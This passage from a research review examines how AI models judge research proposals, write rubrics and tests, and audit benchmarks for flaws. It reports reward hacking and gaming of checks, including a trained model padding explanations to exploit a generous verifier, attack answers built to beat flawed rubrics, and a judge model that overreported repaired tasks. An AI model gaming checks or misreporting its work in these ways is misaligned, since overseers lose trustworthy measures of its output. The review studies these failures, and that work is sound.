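The team recorded the discussions, and Fable 5 sorted 129 disagreements by their main cause. In 23%, the researchers made different predictions, for instance about how well a technique would generalise. In 21%, they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently. In 17%, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one did not know about relevant earlier work. In 6%, both found the text confusing, and in 5%, they disagreed about how far a proposal answered its question. The remaining 19% had other causes.

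One pair disagreed about a proposal to check whether jailbreaks leave measurable traces in a model's behaviour. One researcher liked it as a simple first step. Her partner thought it only did what the prompt asked and preferred a more novel idea. Both kept their rankings after discussing it.

Nearly a quarter of the disagreements come from misreadings and confusing text, which clearer writing or more time would fix. Differences in expectations and priorities account for almost twice as many, and more careful reading won't remove those. Experienced people who fully understand a proposal can still disagree about whether it is worth doing, and a model that predicted one person's judgments perfectly would often be wrong about another's.

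### What reviewing costs

The four raters each spent about 30 minutes on a question, including discussion, so judging its three drafts took two hours of rater time. That is less than the 5.5 hours researchers in Si and colleagues' study took to write a single idea.

However, the two hours don't reliably produce a choice. If about a fifth of judgements are strongly confident after discussion, each of those takes around two and a half hours of rater time, and other researchers agree with it about two times in three. The team also spends rater time on the remaining judgements, which are no better than chance.

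A commenter on LessWrong worked out that each rater had about ten minutes per proposal and doubted that this was enough for either people or models to form a considered opinion. More time might help, but if four raters spent half an hour each on every proposal, the 135 proposals would take 270 hours.

The large number of drafts a model can produce makes this problem worse. Reading all 3,600 first drafts for the 45 questions at six minutes each would take one person 360 hours, so a model has to make the early cuts. The claim that drafting with a model saves time is most plausible when any decent draft will do, or when a group already reviews many proposals and would add only a few more. It is least plausible when the team wants the best of many drafts, because reviewing then takes a lot of time and the model's own choice is least reliable.

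### Is agreement with researchers the right yardstick?

All of these scores measure agreement with a small group of people. Researchers who trained in the same programmes and read the same blogs could share a blind spot, and a model that avoided it would score lower on TASTE. All ten raters came from two organisations. Under their rubric, they were to judge as a mentor in Anthropic's Fellows Program would, and the top score was defined partly as an idea that would make a good post on Anthropic's alignment blog. The team checked each label against people outside the discussion, so the discussion itself isn't the problem, but those people had the same background and used the same rubric.

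Reviewers have been wrong as a group before. In Si and colleagues' execution study, they liked a model's ideas on paper but liked them much less once people had carried them out. TASTE could be checked the same way by running both projects in some pairs and seeing which turned out better. At the Fellows Program's usual project size, ten pairs would take more than 13 person-years.

Measures that take less work to collect have much the same weakness. *TastyBench* has models predict how quickly papers gather citations, which it describes as probably a flawed proxy for good research. *IdeaTaste* uses what research communities later published. If a whole field undervalues a problem, its citations and publications will reflect that.

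Experts in other areas don't agree with each other much more. In *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026), a panel of model judges rated the novelty of 98 natural language processing proposals. Its ratings correlated with the experts' at 0.39, almost the same as an estimate of how well the experts agree with each other. The interval around that difference runs from −0.30 to +0.25, so the models could be much worse or much better than the experts.

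The objection limits what TASTE can show, because a score doesn't measure whether the preferred projects would make AI safer. The benchmark is still useful, since a team that wants a model to stand in for its own researchers on a first read should measure how well the model agrees with them.

### Judging arguments instead of proposals

Another approach is to judge something smaller, such as a single argument. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, collected 951 critiques of 442 short texts on topics such as AI safety, ethics and decision theory (the study of rational choice). The questions have no accessible right answer, but the researchers expect that people who disagree about the conclusion can still agree on whether an objection is good. Raters score each critique from 0 to 1 on several qualities, including how central its target is, how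 strongly it attacks that target and whether its claims are correct, and then give an overall score.

One example is an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. One critique of it is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is wrong because that premise only reports what she believes, and the moral claim is hidden in the second premise. Three human raters gave the critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9 and called it excellent.

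Four to six people independently rated 52 critiques, then spent seven to eight hours discussing their scores. They were told not to change a score just because others disagreed. Only three large disagreements remained, one of them about how to read the text. On a weighted measure of error, the raters' final scores differed from the group average by 0.06 to 0.07, while those of GPT-5, the best model in the paper, differed by 0.17. Before the discussion, the raters' scores differed from that average by 0.08 to 0.13, which was still less than GPT-5's.

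That is much better agreement than TASTE's raters reached, but the two measures aren't directly comparable, and the critiques varied more obviously in quality. Cooper and colleagues warn that model-written critiques were disproportionately weak and often recognisable, so a judge could do well by spotting the style. The ratings also came mostly from one person, Emery Cooper, who rated 946 of the 951 critiques.

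The dataset, now called LMCA, has since grown to 1,461 arguments with 2,140 ratings. It makes up 60% of the Conceptual Reasoning Index, which researchers at Redwood Research and Anthropic published in August 2026. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, explains that the LMCA score is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Because the experts' own ratings are noisy, the best achievable score is probably about 85.

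The other 40% of the index doesn't depend on agreement with raters. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) splits it equally between two tests. ACCoRD checks whether a model's answers are consistent with each other, for example whether it ever gives "A and B" a higher probability than A alone. Models generated nearly 14,000 of these checks, and the index uses only the 567 that people also reviewed and approved. DTBench has 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory, with answers that a second expert confirmed.

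A consistency test doesn't require knowing the right answer, so it can reveal that a model is a bad judge even when the raters share a blind spot. A model that passes may still be wrong, because it could make the same mistake every time.

Opus 5 had the highest score on the index, 73.6 out of 100, against an estimated ceiling of about 91. It scored 51% on TASTE. Part of the gap between the two scores may be noise, since TASTE has only 92 pairs. The tasks also differ, because a critique can mostly be checked against the text it attacks, while judging a research proposal partly requires predicting how experiments will turn out. TASTE's raters disagreed most often about those predictions.

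This suggests asking a model for objections to a draft and judging each one, instead of asking which draft is best. The index does not yet measure how well models write objections, but Cooper and colleagues hope to add that. They also report that a model given the rubric and a few rated examples scores new arguments fairly accurately.

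## Letting models write the success criteria

People wrote the rubrics that models applied in the TASTE and LMCA tests. Leike suggests letting agents optimise against a rubric on fuzzy tasks, but each task needs a new rubric, and a good one takes a long time to write. Several groups have therefore asked models to write the criteria. Most of these groups extract the criteria from published papers, because a paper already describes a solution to its problem.

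### Extracting problems and rubrics from papers

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, used language models to write success criteria from thousands of papers. They wanted to train a model to write better research plans, which takes many research goals and a way to score plans for each one. Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model, reads a paper and describes up to three insights, meaning ways of solving the problem that are new to it. For each insight, it writes a research goal describing the situation before the researchers had the insight, a reference solution, and 15 rubric items that each test something a valid plan must have. Claude Sonnet 4 then cuts each rubric to 10 items, scores all the parts of each candidate and keeps the best candidate.

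One extracted goal is to find a way to improve the documentation that language models read when they use software tools. The method must be fully automatic, work for many tools and keep up as the tools change. About half of the ten rubric items repeat requirements like these. The rest cover requirements that aren't stated in the goal, such as exploring a wide range of uses and working with different language models. One item requires the method to decide when to stop editing by comparing consecutive versions of the documentation.

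The model in training, Qwen3-30B, is given only the goal and writes a plan. A frozen copy of the same model grades the plan using the rubric and the reference solution. For each rubric item, the grader lists which of seven general guidelines the relevant part of the plan breaks, for instance by being vague or overlooking a flaw. The item counts only if that list is empty, and the reward is the share of items that count. Plans over 750 words lose points, because longer plans address more items and model judges tend to favour length.

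### What the experts thought of the plans and the rubrics

Goel and colleagues recruited 25 experts, from graduate students to senior practitioners, to compare plans from the trained and untrained models on 100 machine learning goals. Three experts judged each goal, at 45 minutes per judgement, or 225 hours in total. They preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time and gave it an average score of 7.89 out of 10, against 7.31 for the untrained model's. They thought it met the goal's requirements better in 77% of comparisons and would lead to better results in 73%. But they preferred it in only 44% of comparisons on clarity and 36% on feasibility.

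The grader probably caused the feasibility problem. During training, it gave the plans higher and higher marks for cost and effort, while Claude Sonnet 4, which Goel and colleagues used as an outside check, gave them lower ones. The two graders' overall scores also diverged after about 120 training steps, when the plans began to fill with superfluous detail, so the team used the model from step 100. They could do this because a stronger grader existed, and they point out that a company training a frontier model would need human experts for this check.

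The experts also rated the rubric items, giving them 4.3 out of 5 on average and judging 84% of them at least necessary for a good plan. A good plan could therefore do without one or two of the ten items in a typical rubric. At the same rate, the 6,872 training goals in the machine learning data would come with about 11,000 unnecessary requirements. The ratings cover only the items in each rubric, so they provide little evidence about what the rubrics leave out.

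Another result casts doubt on the rubrics, or on how strictly the models applied them. Claude Sonnet 4 found that the reference solutions, which Llama 4 Maverick had summarised from the papers, satisfied only 24% of the rubric items. Goel and colleagues blame the summaries, which were vague and left out important details. But a rubric still needs checking before anyone relies on it if its own reference solution fails most of the items.

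### PaperBench, where the authors helped

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) is an OpenAI benchmark in which agents try to replicate 20 machine learning papers without seeing the original code. Each paper has a tree-shaped rubric that divides the replication into the paper's main contributions, then divides those into smaller requirements until an expert could check each one in under 15 minutes. The 20 trees have 8,316 of these final requirements, called leaves, and a grader passes or fails each one. Every other node gets the weighted average of the scores below it.

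In a hypothetical example, a paper has a main result with weight 3 and a side experiment with weight 1. The main result has three leaves: correct code (weight 1), a completed run (weight 1) and matching numbers (weight 2). A submission that writes and runs the code but gets different numbers scores 50% on the main result. If it never attempts the side experiment, its final score is (3 × 50% + 1 × 0%) ÷ 4, or 37.5%.

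Starace and colleagues wrote each paper's rubric with one of its authors. This took several weeks per paper, from first reading to final sign-off, and was the most time-consuming part of building the benchmark. The team also found it hard to train other people to write rubrics of the same quality. The papers' authors could clarify unclear points, which a model that reads only the paper can't do. Grading one submission by hand took tens of hours, so the team had a model do it. The model's F1 score, which combines the share of its passes that were right with the share of deserved passes it found, was 0.83 when measured against human graders.

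The paper recommends exploring whether models can help write rubrics. A rubric is easier to write for a replication than for a plan, because the original paper contains the right answer. A replication rubric can fairly require that removing some component lowers the method's score, as it did in the original, whereas a rubric for a plan has to allow for good approaches the authors never considered.

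### Automatic rubrics since then

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes an earlier method in which OpenAI models turned reference answers in medicine and science into rubrics of 7 to 20 items and labelled each item essential, important, optional or pitfall. Models write worse rubrics without a reference answer. *RubricRAG* (2026) compares model-written rubrics with human ones and reports that off-the-shelf models miss the finer and more clinical criteria. Showing them examples helped a little, and fine-tuning helped more.

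Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *PaperGym*, tried to fix a weakness in rubrics like those of Goel and colleagues. When a model draws the goal and the rubric from the same text, some criteria only restate the goal, and a plan can satisfy them by paraphrasing it. In the existing datasets that Wang and colleagues checked, a reader could infer 11.9% to 34.1% of the criteria from the question alone. They wrote each question from a paper's aims and background, and took the reference answer behind the criteria from its method and experiments, which cut the share to 3.7% across 20,000 papers.

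Their change has a drawback that the 3.7% figure doesn't measure. A criterion that restates the goal doesn't help distinguish between plans, but it is fair because any valid plan must meet it. A criterion that comes from the authors' method may reject a good plan that uses another method. GPT-5.1 satisfied only 37% of the criteria on methods in PaperGym's test set and 34% of those on experiments. It may plan badly, or it may have made reasonable choices that differ from the authors', and we can't tell which from the scores.

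Other groups have people check the model's criteria or use one general rubric for every paper. For *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation* (2026), GPT-5.4 drafted rubrics of 10 to 15 items for each section of a paper, and the researchers reviewed and corrected them. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) uses the same five-part rubric for every paper. It covers how closely the agent's figure matches the original, whether the result supports the paper's claim, whether the experiment tests what the paper describes, how well the agent uses its computing budget, and whether it cheats.

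Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *ResearchGym*, don't use rubrics. They take a paper's code, remove its method, and keep the datasets, baselines and scripts that computed the published scores. Any method that raises the score counts, whether or not it resembles the original. To check the setup, they put the original method back in and found that it closely reproduced the published results. This works for only a few papers. GPT-5 summarised 1,387 candidates, automatic filters cut them to 90, and people chose five.

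### The two ways a criterion can be wrong

An unnecessary rubric item can make a success criterion reject valid work, and a missing item can make it accept invalid work. Equal rates of these two errors can have very different effects, depending on how much of the submitted work is valid.

In this constructed example, agents submit 2,000 solutions to a hard problem and 5% of them are valid. The verifier, which is whatever applies the criterion, accepts 95% of valid submissions and 10% of invalid ones, which sounds quite good. It accepts 95 of the 100 valid solutions and 190 of the 1,900 invalid ones, so two thirds of what it accepts is wrong. The table compares it with two improved verifiers:

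| Verifier | Valid accepted | Invalid accepted | Wrong share of accepted work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 95% of valid, 10% of invalid | 95 | 190 | 67% |
| Accepts all valid, 10% of invalid | 100 | 190 | 66% |
| Accepts 95% of valid, 1% of invalid | 95 | 19 | 17% |

If a share *p* of submissions is valid, and the verifier accepts a share *a* of the valid ones and *b* of the invalid ones, the share of accepted submissions that are invalid is (1 − *p*)*b* ÷ (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*). When valid work is rare, *b* affects this share far more than *a* does. If half the submissions were valid, only one in ten of the solutions the first verifier accepted would be invalid.

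Low success rates are realistic for hard research tasks. In ResearchGym, the GPT-5 agent beat the baselines in one run out of 15. Letting an agent resubmit makes things worse, because a verifier with a 10% chance of accepting each invalid attempt has a 65% chance of accepting at least one of ten independent invalid attempts. An agent that studies the verifier would succeed more often than that.

### Tests written by models

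In software, researchers can measure both errors directly, because they can run a test suite on patches (code changes) that they already know to be right or wrong. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWEPatchTest*, collected 619 programming issues and 82,579 patches that coding agents had written for them. The official tests marked about a third of these as correct. The researchers then had 12 coding agents write their own tests for each issue and ran those tests on every patch:

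| Agent's model | Reproduces the issue | Incorrect patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | No errors at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.3% | 88.6% | 50.2% | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.1% | 83.7% | 62.2% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.2% | 85.9% | 66.8% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.1% | 80.2% | 40.6% | 6.0% |

The last column gives the share of issues on which the tests reproduced the problem, accepted every correct patch and rejected every incorrect one. The best agent scored 9.21%, a figure other researchers have mistakenly cited as the share of all model-written test suites that accept correct patches and reject incorrect ones. The standard is hard to meet because each issue has about 45 correct and 89 incorrect patches on average, and one mistake fails the whole suite. Lu and colleagues also removed the easiest issues beforehand.

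The averages are more useful for judging a criterion. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected half of the correct patches. In the constructed example, a verifier with the same error rates would accept 50 valid solutions and up to 217 invalid ones, so up to about four fifths of the accepted solutions would be invalid.

Some of these errors come from ambiguous task descriptions. One issue in the study concerned the setting that tells a web server which addresses to listen on. The model's tests required an error when the setting was empty, while the official tests instead checked the order of the addresses. The issue specified neither requirement, but the benchmark counted the model as wrong.

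In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) studied a smaller task, using Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, to write tests that would block patches that passed the official tests without fixing the issue. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result on the official fix, 65 rejected it. The causes were ordinary bugs, such as a wrong import path or a check that demanded the opposite of the documented behaviour. A second model then judged whether each test blocked its target patch. Rajan could check 61 of its positive verdicts by running the tests, and 30 were wrong. In one run, the judge reported that seven of eight tasks were repaired, but only one was.

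The method did much better when every test was run against both the right and the wrong patch. Rajan later used it on 324 wrong fixes in a coding agent's training data and got a working test for 290 of them. Models can therefore save a lot of work on tests when people have known right and wrong answers to check the tests against. The first part of Rajan's study shows that another model's approval is a poor substitute for that check.

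### Rubrics written by models

*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests model-written rubrics on 169 tasks where the honest answer is that the evidence doesn't settle the question. Each task has a small set of documents, a question worded to elicit a firm conclusion, and a certificate stating what the evidence does and doesn't allow an answer to claim. A model writes a rubric from the question and documents, without seeing the certificate. Claude Opus 5 then attacks the rubric by writing an answer designed to score well on it, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scores both this answer and an honest one. The attack succeeds if its answer scores at least as high as the honest one and a checker, also Opus 5, finds that it violates the certificate.

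One task was to give the exact probability that ivermectin prevents COVID-19. The documents report no trials on prevention, so there is no number to give. A rubric written by one of Anthropic's Sonnet models gave full marks on one criterion for answering 0.0%, on the reasoning that no trials meant no effect. The attacker gave that answer and scored 100, while the honest answer scored 36.

On 150 of the tasks, attacks succeeded against 8% of the rubrics that Opus 5 wrote and 26% of those by GPT-5.4-mini, with nine other models in between. On 45 hard tasks, chosen because at least two of three reference models had failed them, the rates ran from 36% to 98%. Rubrics from seven of the eleven models did worse there than a crude rubric that rewards decisive answers, which had a 64% attack success rate. Adding an instruction to reward faithful use of the evidence lowered the rate for Opus 5 from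 36% to 22%, and for Sonnet 5 from 67% to 49%.

No attack succeeded on the hard tasks when the rubric followed the certificate. This is unsurprising, because the checker uses the same certificate to decide what counts as a violation. The result shows that someone who already knows the catch can write a sound rubric for these tasks. The percentages also depend heavily on the checker. When Qin and colleagues kept 45 rubrics and attacks fixed and changed only the model that looked for violations, the success rate was 33% with Opus 5, 76% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash.

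These tasks resemble a common situation in research, where an agent investigating whether a safety technique works may have to report that its experiment was inconclusive. That report would lose points under a rubric with an item for "states a clear conclusion", which would give the agent a reason to overclaim.

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, show that a model can learn to exploit a flawed criterion. They trained a small model to explain why access rules allowed or blocked a request, a task where a program can work out exactly which facts decided the outcome. They deliberately weakened the verifiers used in training. One checked that the model's reasons were enough to explain the decision, but did not penalise irrelevant ones. The model learned to list eight reasons where three mattered. Its score under that verifier reached 0.94 while its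 true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67.

A language model acting as judge did no harm in this setting, nor did other verifiers that still ranked the answers correctly. Errors that made a verifier too generous did more damage than errors that made it too strict, though the size of the difference varied between runs. Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues tested each verifier on prepared explanations of known quality and counted how often it preferred the worse of two. That count, whether the verifier was too generous, and a short trial run together predicted the kind of failure that followed.

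A team could similarly test a research rubric before giving it to an agent by scoring a few plans that experts consider good and a few that they know to be worthless. This takes hours, not the weeks that PaperBench's rubrics needed. It would catch the problem with the ivermectin rubric if someone on the team already knew that 0.0% was a bad answer.

### What a finished paper leaves out

A rubric drawn from a finished paper rewards the paper's own method. In the tool documentation example, a plan that stopped editing when results on a separate set of test tasks stopped improving would also prevent overfitting, but it would fail the item about comparing consecutive versions. The unnecessary 16% of items may include many like this one, and an expert who has just read the paper's solution could easily overlook others.

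Unexpected results are harder to include in a rubric. Goel and colleagues told the model to leave out specific outcomes a planner couldn't have predicted, and Wang and colleagues removed numerical results from their summaries. That is fair to the planner, but a rubric extracted from a paper is still limited to what its authors thought to look for. A rubric from the MASK paper could give credit for measuring honesty and accuracy separately, because the paper did so. A plan that included a measurement the paper never considered would earn nothing for it, and might lose marks for being complicated.

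Goel and colleagues also took their machine learning goals from papers accepted at two leading conferences, and their test goals from roughly the top 2%. A model given only successful papers gets few examples of approaches that looked promising but failed, and a specification needs those examples in its list of known invalid solutions.

If nobody has solved a problem, there is no paper from which to extract its rubric. Training on rubrics from other papers may still help a model plan work on the problem. The model that Goel and colleagues trained on medical papers also improved by 15% on machine learning goals, according to the model graders, so it seems to have learned habits that carry over, such as being thorough. Writing the success criterion is harder because it depends on the specific problem. In the honesty example, the criterion has to reject a model that recognises test questions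 and lies everywhere else, and there is no published solution yet from which to extract that requirement.

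## Reading task descriptions for ambiguities and errors

A language model can also look for flaws in an existing specification. The method that takes the least compute is to have the model read everything that defines the task, without attempting it, and report any inconsistencies. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from published benchmarks, which their creators had usually checked by hand.

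### Comparing the parts of a task

*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchGuard, a tool for benchmarks in which agents write and run code. BenchGuard puts each task's instruction, reference solution, grading script and computing environment into one prompt and asks a model to compare them.

One of its test cases was ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks that had already gone through several rounds of expert review. One task told the agent to analyse a file called ecg_1000hz.csv, while the reference solution read a different file. Another asked for a list of drugs in SMILES, which represents a molecule's structure as a string of characters, but the grading script searched the list for names such as "Foscarnet", so an agent that followed the instruction would have failed. Each part looks reasonable to a reviewer who reads it separately. Tu and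 colleagues think that people who already have a solution in mind take its choices for granted and forget to write them down.

BenchGuard sorts flaws into 14 kinds:

| Where the flaw is | Kinds of flaw |
|---|---|
| Reference solution | wrong method; wrong data; output in the wrong format |
| Grading script | judge tied to one approach; checks something the task didn't ask for; misses valid output formats; wrong numerical tolerance; expects identical results from a random process |
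| Instruction | missing information; contradiction; impossible task |
| Environment | missing or conflicting software; wrong file paths; not enough time, computing or network access |

Most of the grading flaws on this list make a benchmark reject good work. Only a loose tolerance or a script that checks the wrong thing would let bad work pass. That emphasis suits people who want fair scores for agents, but accepting bad work is the greater risk for a team that delegates hard research.

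The prompt has the model work out what the instruction requires, trace the reference solution and the grading script line by line, and then look for gaps in the instruction and problems in the environment. The model ignores any gap that an agent could fill by looking at the files, such as a column name, and reports choices that the files don't determine, such as a statistical threshold. Finally, it merges findings that a single fix would resolve.

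The model gives each finding a severity and estimates the probability that the flaw is real. BenchGuard labels findings "confirmed" from 0.8 upwards, "likely" from 0.55 and "possible" from 0.3, and drops the rest. "Confirmed" only means that the model is confident. Tu and colleagues warn that these estimates are not calibrated and that an expert still has to judge each finding.

### How many of the findings were right

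BenchGuard's audits of ScienceAgentBench found 12 defects that the benchmark's creators confirmed. Claude Opus 4.6 identified 10 of them, and each of the four other models identified 7. These figures overstate how well BenchGuard detects defects, because the 12 came from its own audits and nobody knows how many it missed.

BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark, was a fairer test of BenchGuard. Domain experts had reviewed 50 of the benchmark's tasks without using BenchGuard and revised 17. Phylo, the company that published the revisions, also employs four of BenchGuard's six authors. Tu and colleagues split the revisions into 24 issues, 21 of which were missing or ambiguous information in the instruction. For example, one question asked for an "average density", which could mean the density of the whole genome or the mean over its chromosomes.

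Opus 4.6 identified 13 of the 24 issues exactly, the most of any single model, and the five models together identified 20. They also raised many false alarms. All 383 findings in this table had cleared the 0.3 threshold, and a flaw that several models reported appears several times:

| What the five models' findings turned out to be | Number |
|---|---|
| Matched an expert revision, exactly or partly | 111 |
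| General complaints about grading, with no effect shown | 112 |
| Objections to defensible scientific choices | 48 |
| Requests for information the environment already supplied | 44 |
| Clarifications that would not change any score | 44 |
| Contradictions that could change the answer, absent from the expert revisions | 24 |

About two thirds of the findings were therefore of little or no use. Keeping only the issues that at least three models identified would leave fewer findings to read, but it would also cut the issues found from 20 to 11, so a team that wants to catch most flaws has to read the unhelpful findings too.

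The five-model audit cost $14.38 and took under 12 minutes. Sorting the 272 findings that matched no expert revision took less than an hour, or about 13 seconds each, which was possible because every finding cites the lines it is about. People who know a benchmark less well would probably need longer, but even an afternoon is little time for checking 50 tasks.

The last 24 findings concerned five tasks, and the problems in these tasks have not yet been independently confirmed. In one, the reference solution silently leaves out two samples that the instruction never mentions. All five models flagged this, but the experts had not. In another, the grading code strips the minus sign from an answer. Models therefore save work on finding contradictions in specifications, and they find things that careful people miss.

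### Adding records of agents' attempts

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) presents Auto Benchmark Audit, an agent that opens a task's files itself and can run commands. In static mode it sees only the task definition. In trajectory mode it also reads records of agents' attempts and the test output. It rates an issue as minor if a competent developer could work out what the task requires with some effort, and as major if expertise wouldn't help.

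In static mode, the auditor found major issues in 25.7% of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, and minor ones in another 15.1%. Using the same model as BenchGuard, it identified 15 of 24 BIXBench issues, compared with BenchGuard's 13. Half of its findings on the revised tasks exactly matched an issue, compared with 39% of BenchGuard's. It cost about $0.60 per task with Opus 4.7, while BenchGuard cost $0.12 with Opus 4.6.

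Wang and colleagues compared the two modes on eight benchmarks. The auditor found major issues in 8.5 percentage points more of the tasks, on average, when it had the records. Static mode rated as major an average of only 53% of the issues that trajectory mode rated as major. An audit without records therefore misses or underrates nearly half of the serious problems that an audit with records reports, though Wang and colleagues take the overlap as a sign that static audits are robust. The records reveal faults that appear only when something runs, such as a test that depends on a website whose content has changed.

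BenchGuard's results were less consistent when the models were shown agents' attempts at the tasks. On ScienceAgentBench, seeing the agents' full programs raised GPT-5.4's count from 7 defects to 10 and Opus 4.6's from 10 to 11. On BIXBench, where the models saw only short summaries of the attempts, Gemini 3.0 Flash's count rose from 11 issues to 16, but Opus 4.6's fell from 13 to 8.

Wang and colleagues had experts review 56 major findings from static mode, and the experts judged 73% of them right, or 91% counting partly right ones. For 25 major findings from trajectory mode, on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, the figure was 92%. Better evidence comes from fixes that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had prepared themselves for 22 tasks, because the maintainers weren't judging the tool. Those tasks contained 21 separate issues, and the auditor identified 14 of them exactly and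 another three in part.

Among the nine subject areas, safety and alignment benchmarks had the highest rate of major issues, at 42.2% of tasks, compared with 13.2% in mathematics. About half of the problems were in the grading, which often relies on a language model as judge. The high rate for safety benchmarks is the result that matters most for alignment, but it has the least support, because the experts' sample came from 12 benchmarks on coding, science, office work and similar subjects, with none on safety. The auditor also flagged safety benchmarks very unevenly, marking 115 of 116 tasks in PrefCleanBench and 6 of 200 in SAGE-Eval. When nearly every task in a benchmark is flagged, one shared flaw may explain all the flags, so 42.2% is a poor guide to how often an individual safety task goes wrong.

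### When several models read the same text differently

As part of Auto Benchmark Audit's rubric, the auditor imagines giving five competent developers only the prompt and judges whether most of them would pass the tests. One can actually run a similar experiment by having several models act on the same text and checking whether they do different things.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for ambiguities and errors in developers' written rules for model behaviour in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. Like a problem specification, such rules can contradict each other or leave cases open, and training then pushes different models towards different readings.

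Zhang and colleagues drew random pairs from a list of 3,307 values and had models write requests in which the two values conflict. In one, a user wants a paragraph for the board saying that a move to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered each request. Another model scored how far each answer favoured each value, from 0 (strongly opposed) to 6 (strongly in favour).

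The study calculates the standard deviation of the models' scores on each of the two values and takes the larger as the disagreement on a request. In an invented example, if five models score 6, 6, 5, 1 and 1 on a value, the standard deviation is about 2.3, well above the study's cutoff of 1.5 for high disagreement. Scores of 4, 4, 3, 4 and 3 would give about 0.5.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether disagreement among models points to flaws in the text, using five OpenAI models and OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules. Three models from different companies judged by majority vote whether each answer followed the rules. If five models give quite different answers and the judges reject them all, the rules may leave no acceptable answer. All five answers failed on 1.1% of randomly chosen requests and on 5.1% of requests with high disagreement among the OpenAI models. Within the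 high-disagreement group, the rate rose from 0.7% where disagreement was lowest to 9.7% where it was highest.

In one such case, the rule to assume that users mean well conflicted with the rules about avoiding harm, so both helping and refusing broke a rule. Zhang and colleagues read and described examples like this but did not have independent experts count how many of the flagged requests reveal a real flaw in the rules. Even at the high end, at least one answer passed about 90% of the time. Some of that disagreement probably comes from differences between the five models, which ranged from GPT-4.1 mini to o3.

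Disagreements among the judges are more directly useful to someone who writes success criteria. Each pair of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of answers. In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and a model wrote one. o3 found no falsehood in it, but Claude Sonnet 4 objected that leaving out well-established theories breaks the rule on factual accuracy. The press officer's half-truth in the constructed honesty task raises the same question, but here the disagreement exposed it without anyone having to think of it.

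A team could use the same method on a draft specification by giving the honesty task to several models and asking each to label the half-truths. If their counts of lies differ, the text is ambiguous, and the answers they labeled differently show where.

The method misses an ambiguity when all the models read the text the same way. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, so disagreement was low. But the judges found that the refusals broke the rules on presenting any point of view. Models with similar training are likely to share many such defaults.

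### FrontierMath and SWE-bench Pro

Epoch AI used both models and people in a large audit and correction of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. In May 2026, it announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed that most of the flags were valid and promised a thorough human review before changing anything.

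According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* page, as of 12 June Epoch had corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, for a total of 42%. Models flagged possible errors, and people decided which flags to accept. The final share was larger than the share flagged in May, but Epoch's notices don't separate errors that people found on their own from further ones that models found. According to *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a blog post by the digital agency Digital Applied, scores rose across the board while the ranking of models stayed broadly the same.

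Finding these errors probably took more than reading, because a wrong answer to a mathematics problem doesn't contradict anything else in the file. The reviewer has to do some of the mathematics, and a model can help with that only where it can already do much of the task.

Auto Benchmark Audit flagged 85 of the 731 programming tasks in SWE-bench Pro as having major issues and another 142 as having only minor ones, 31% of the total. Experts did not review any flags from this benchmark. If its major flags are right as often as the 56 that experts reviewed from other benchmarks, between 62 and 77 of the 85 tasks have a real problem.

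The evidence is stronger for SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI had human reviewers screen in 2024. OpenAI stopped using it in February 2026 and cited two of its tasks as examples of unreliable grading. The auditor had flagged both tasks as having major problems without seeing OpenAI's explanation.

### What carries over to alignment problems

In any field, parts of a specification can contradict each other, and a team can check for this with little effort before giving the problem to an agent. Other parts of these audits apply less well to other fields.

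BenchGuard treats an instruction as incomplete if missing information prevents a unique solution. That is sensible for a question about gene expression with one right number. But a research problem should usually leave the method open, and an auditor using this definition would report every open choice as a flaw. An author who accepted all the suggested repairs would prescribe one approach.

The repairs can also change the question. For the two missing samples, Tu and colleagues suggest either mentioning the removal in the instruction or keeping all the samples. These two versions require different analyses, so they recommend that a person approve each repair. One of the expert revisions had a similar problem, since it added a rule about number formats to a question whose grader already accepted both formats.

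Both tools also need a definite way to check the answer. BenchGuard leaves out open-ended conversation, and Wang and colleagues excluded benchmarks with inherently subjective grading because their rubric compares an instruction with a verifiable grader. Many fuzzy alignment tasks would be outside the scope of both tools.

An open alignment problem has no reference solution either. BenchGuard can run with just the instruction and the grading script, but then it can't check for the three kinds of flaw in the reference solution. More importantly, the models can't use the reference solution to find what the instruction leaves out. They could see that one BIXBench question needed a correction for sex only because the reference solution made one. Tu and colleagues report no results without reference solutions, so the recall figures above don't apply to open problems.

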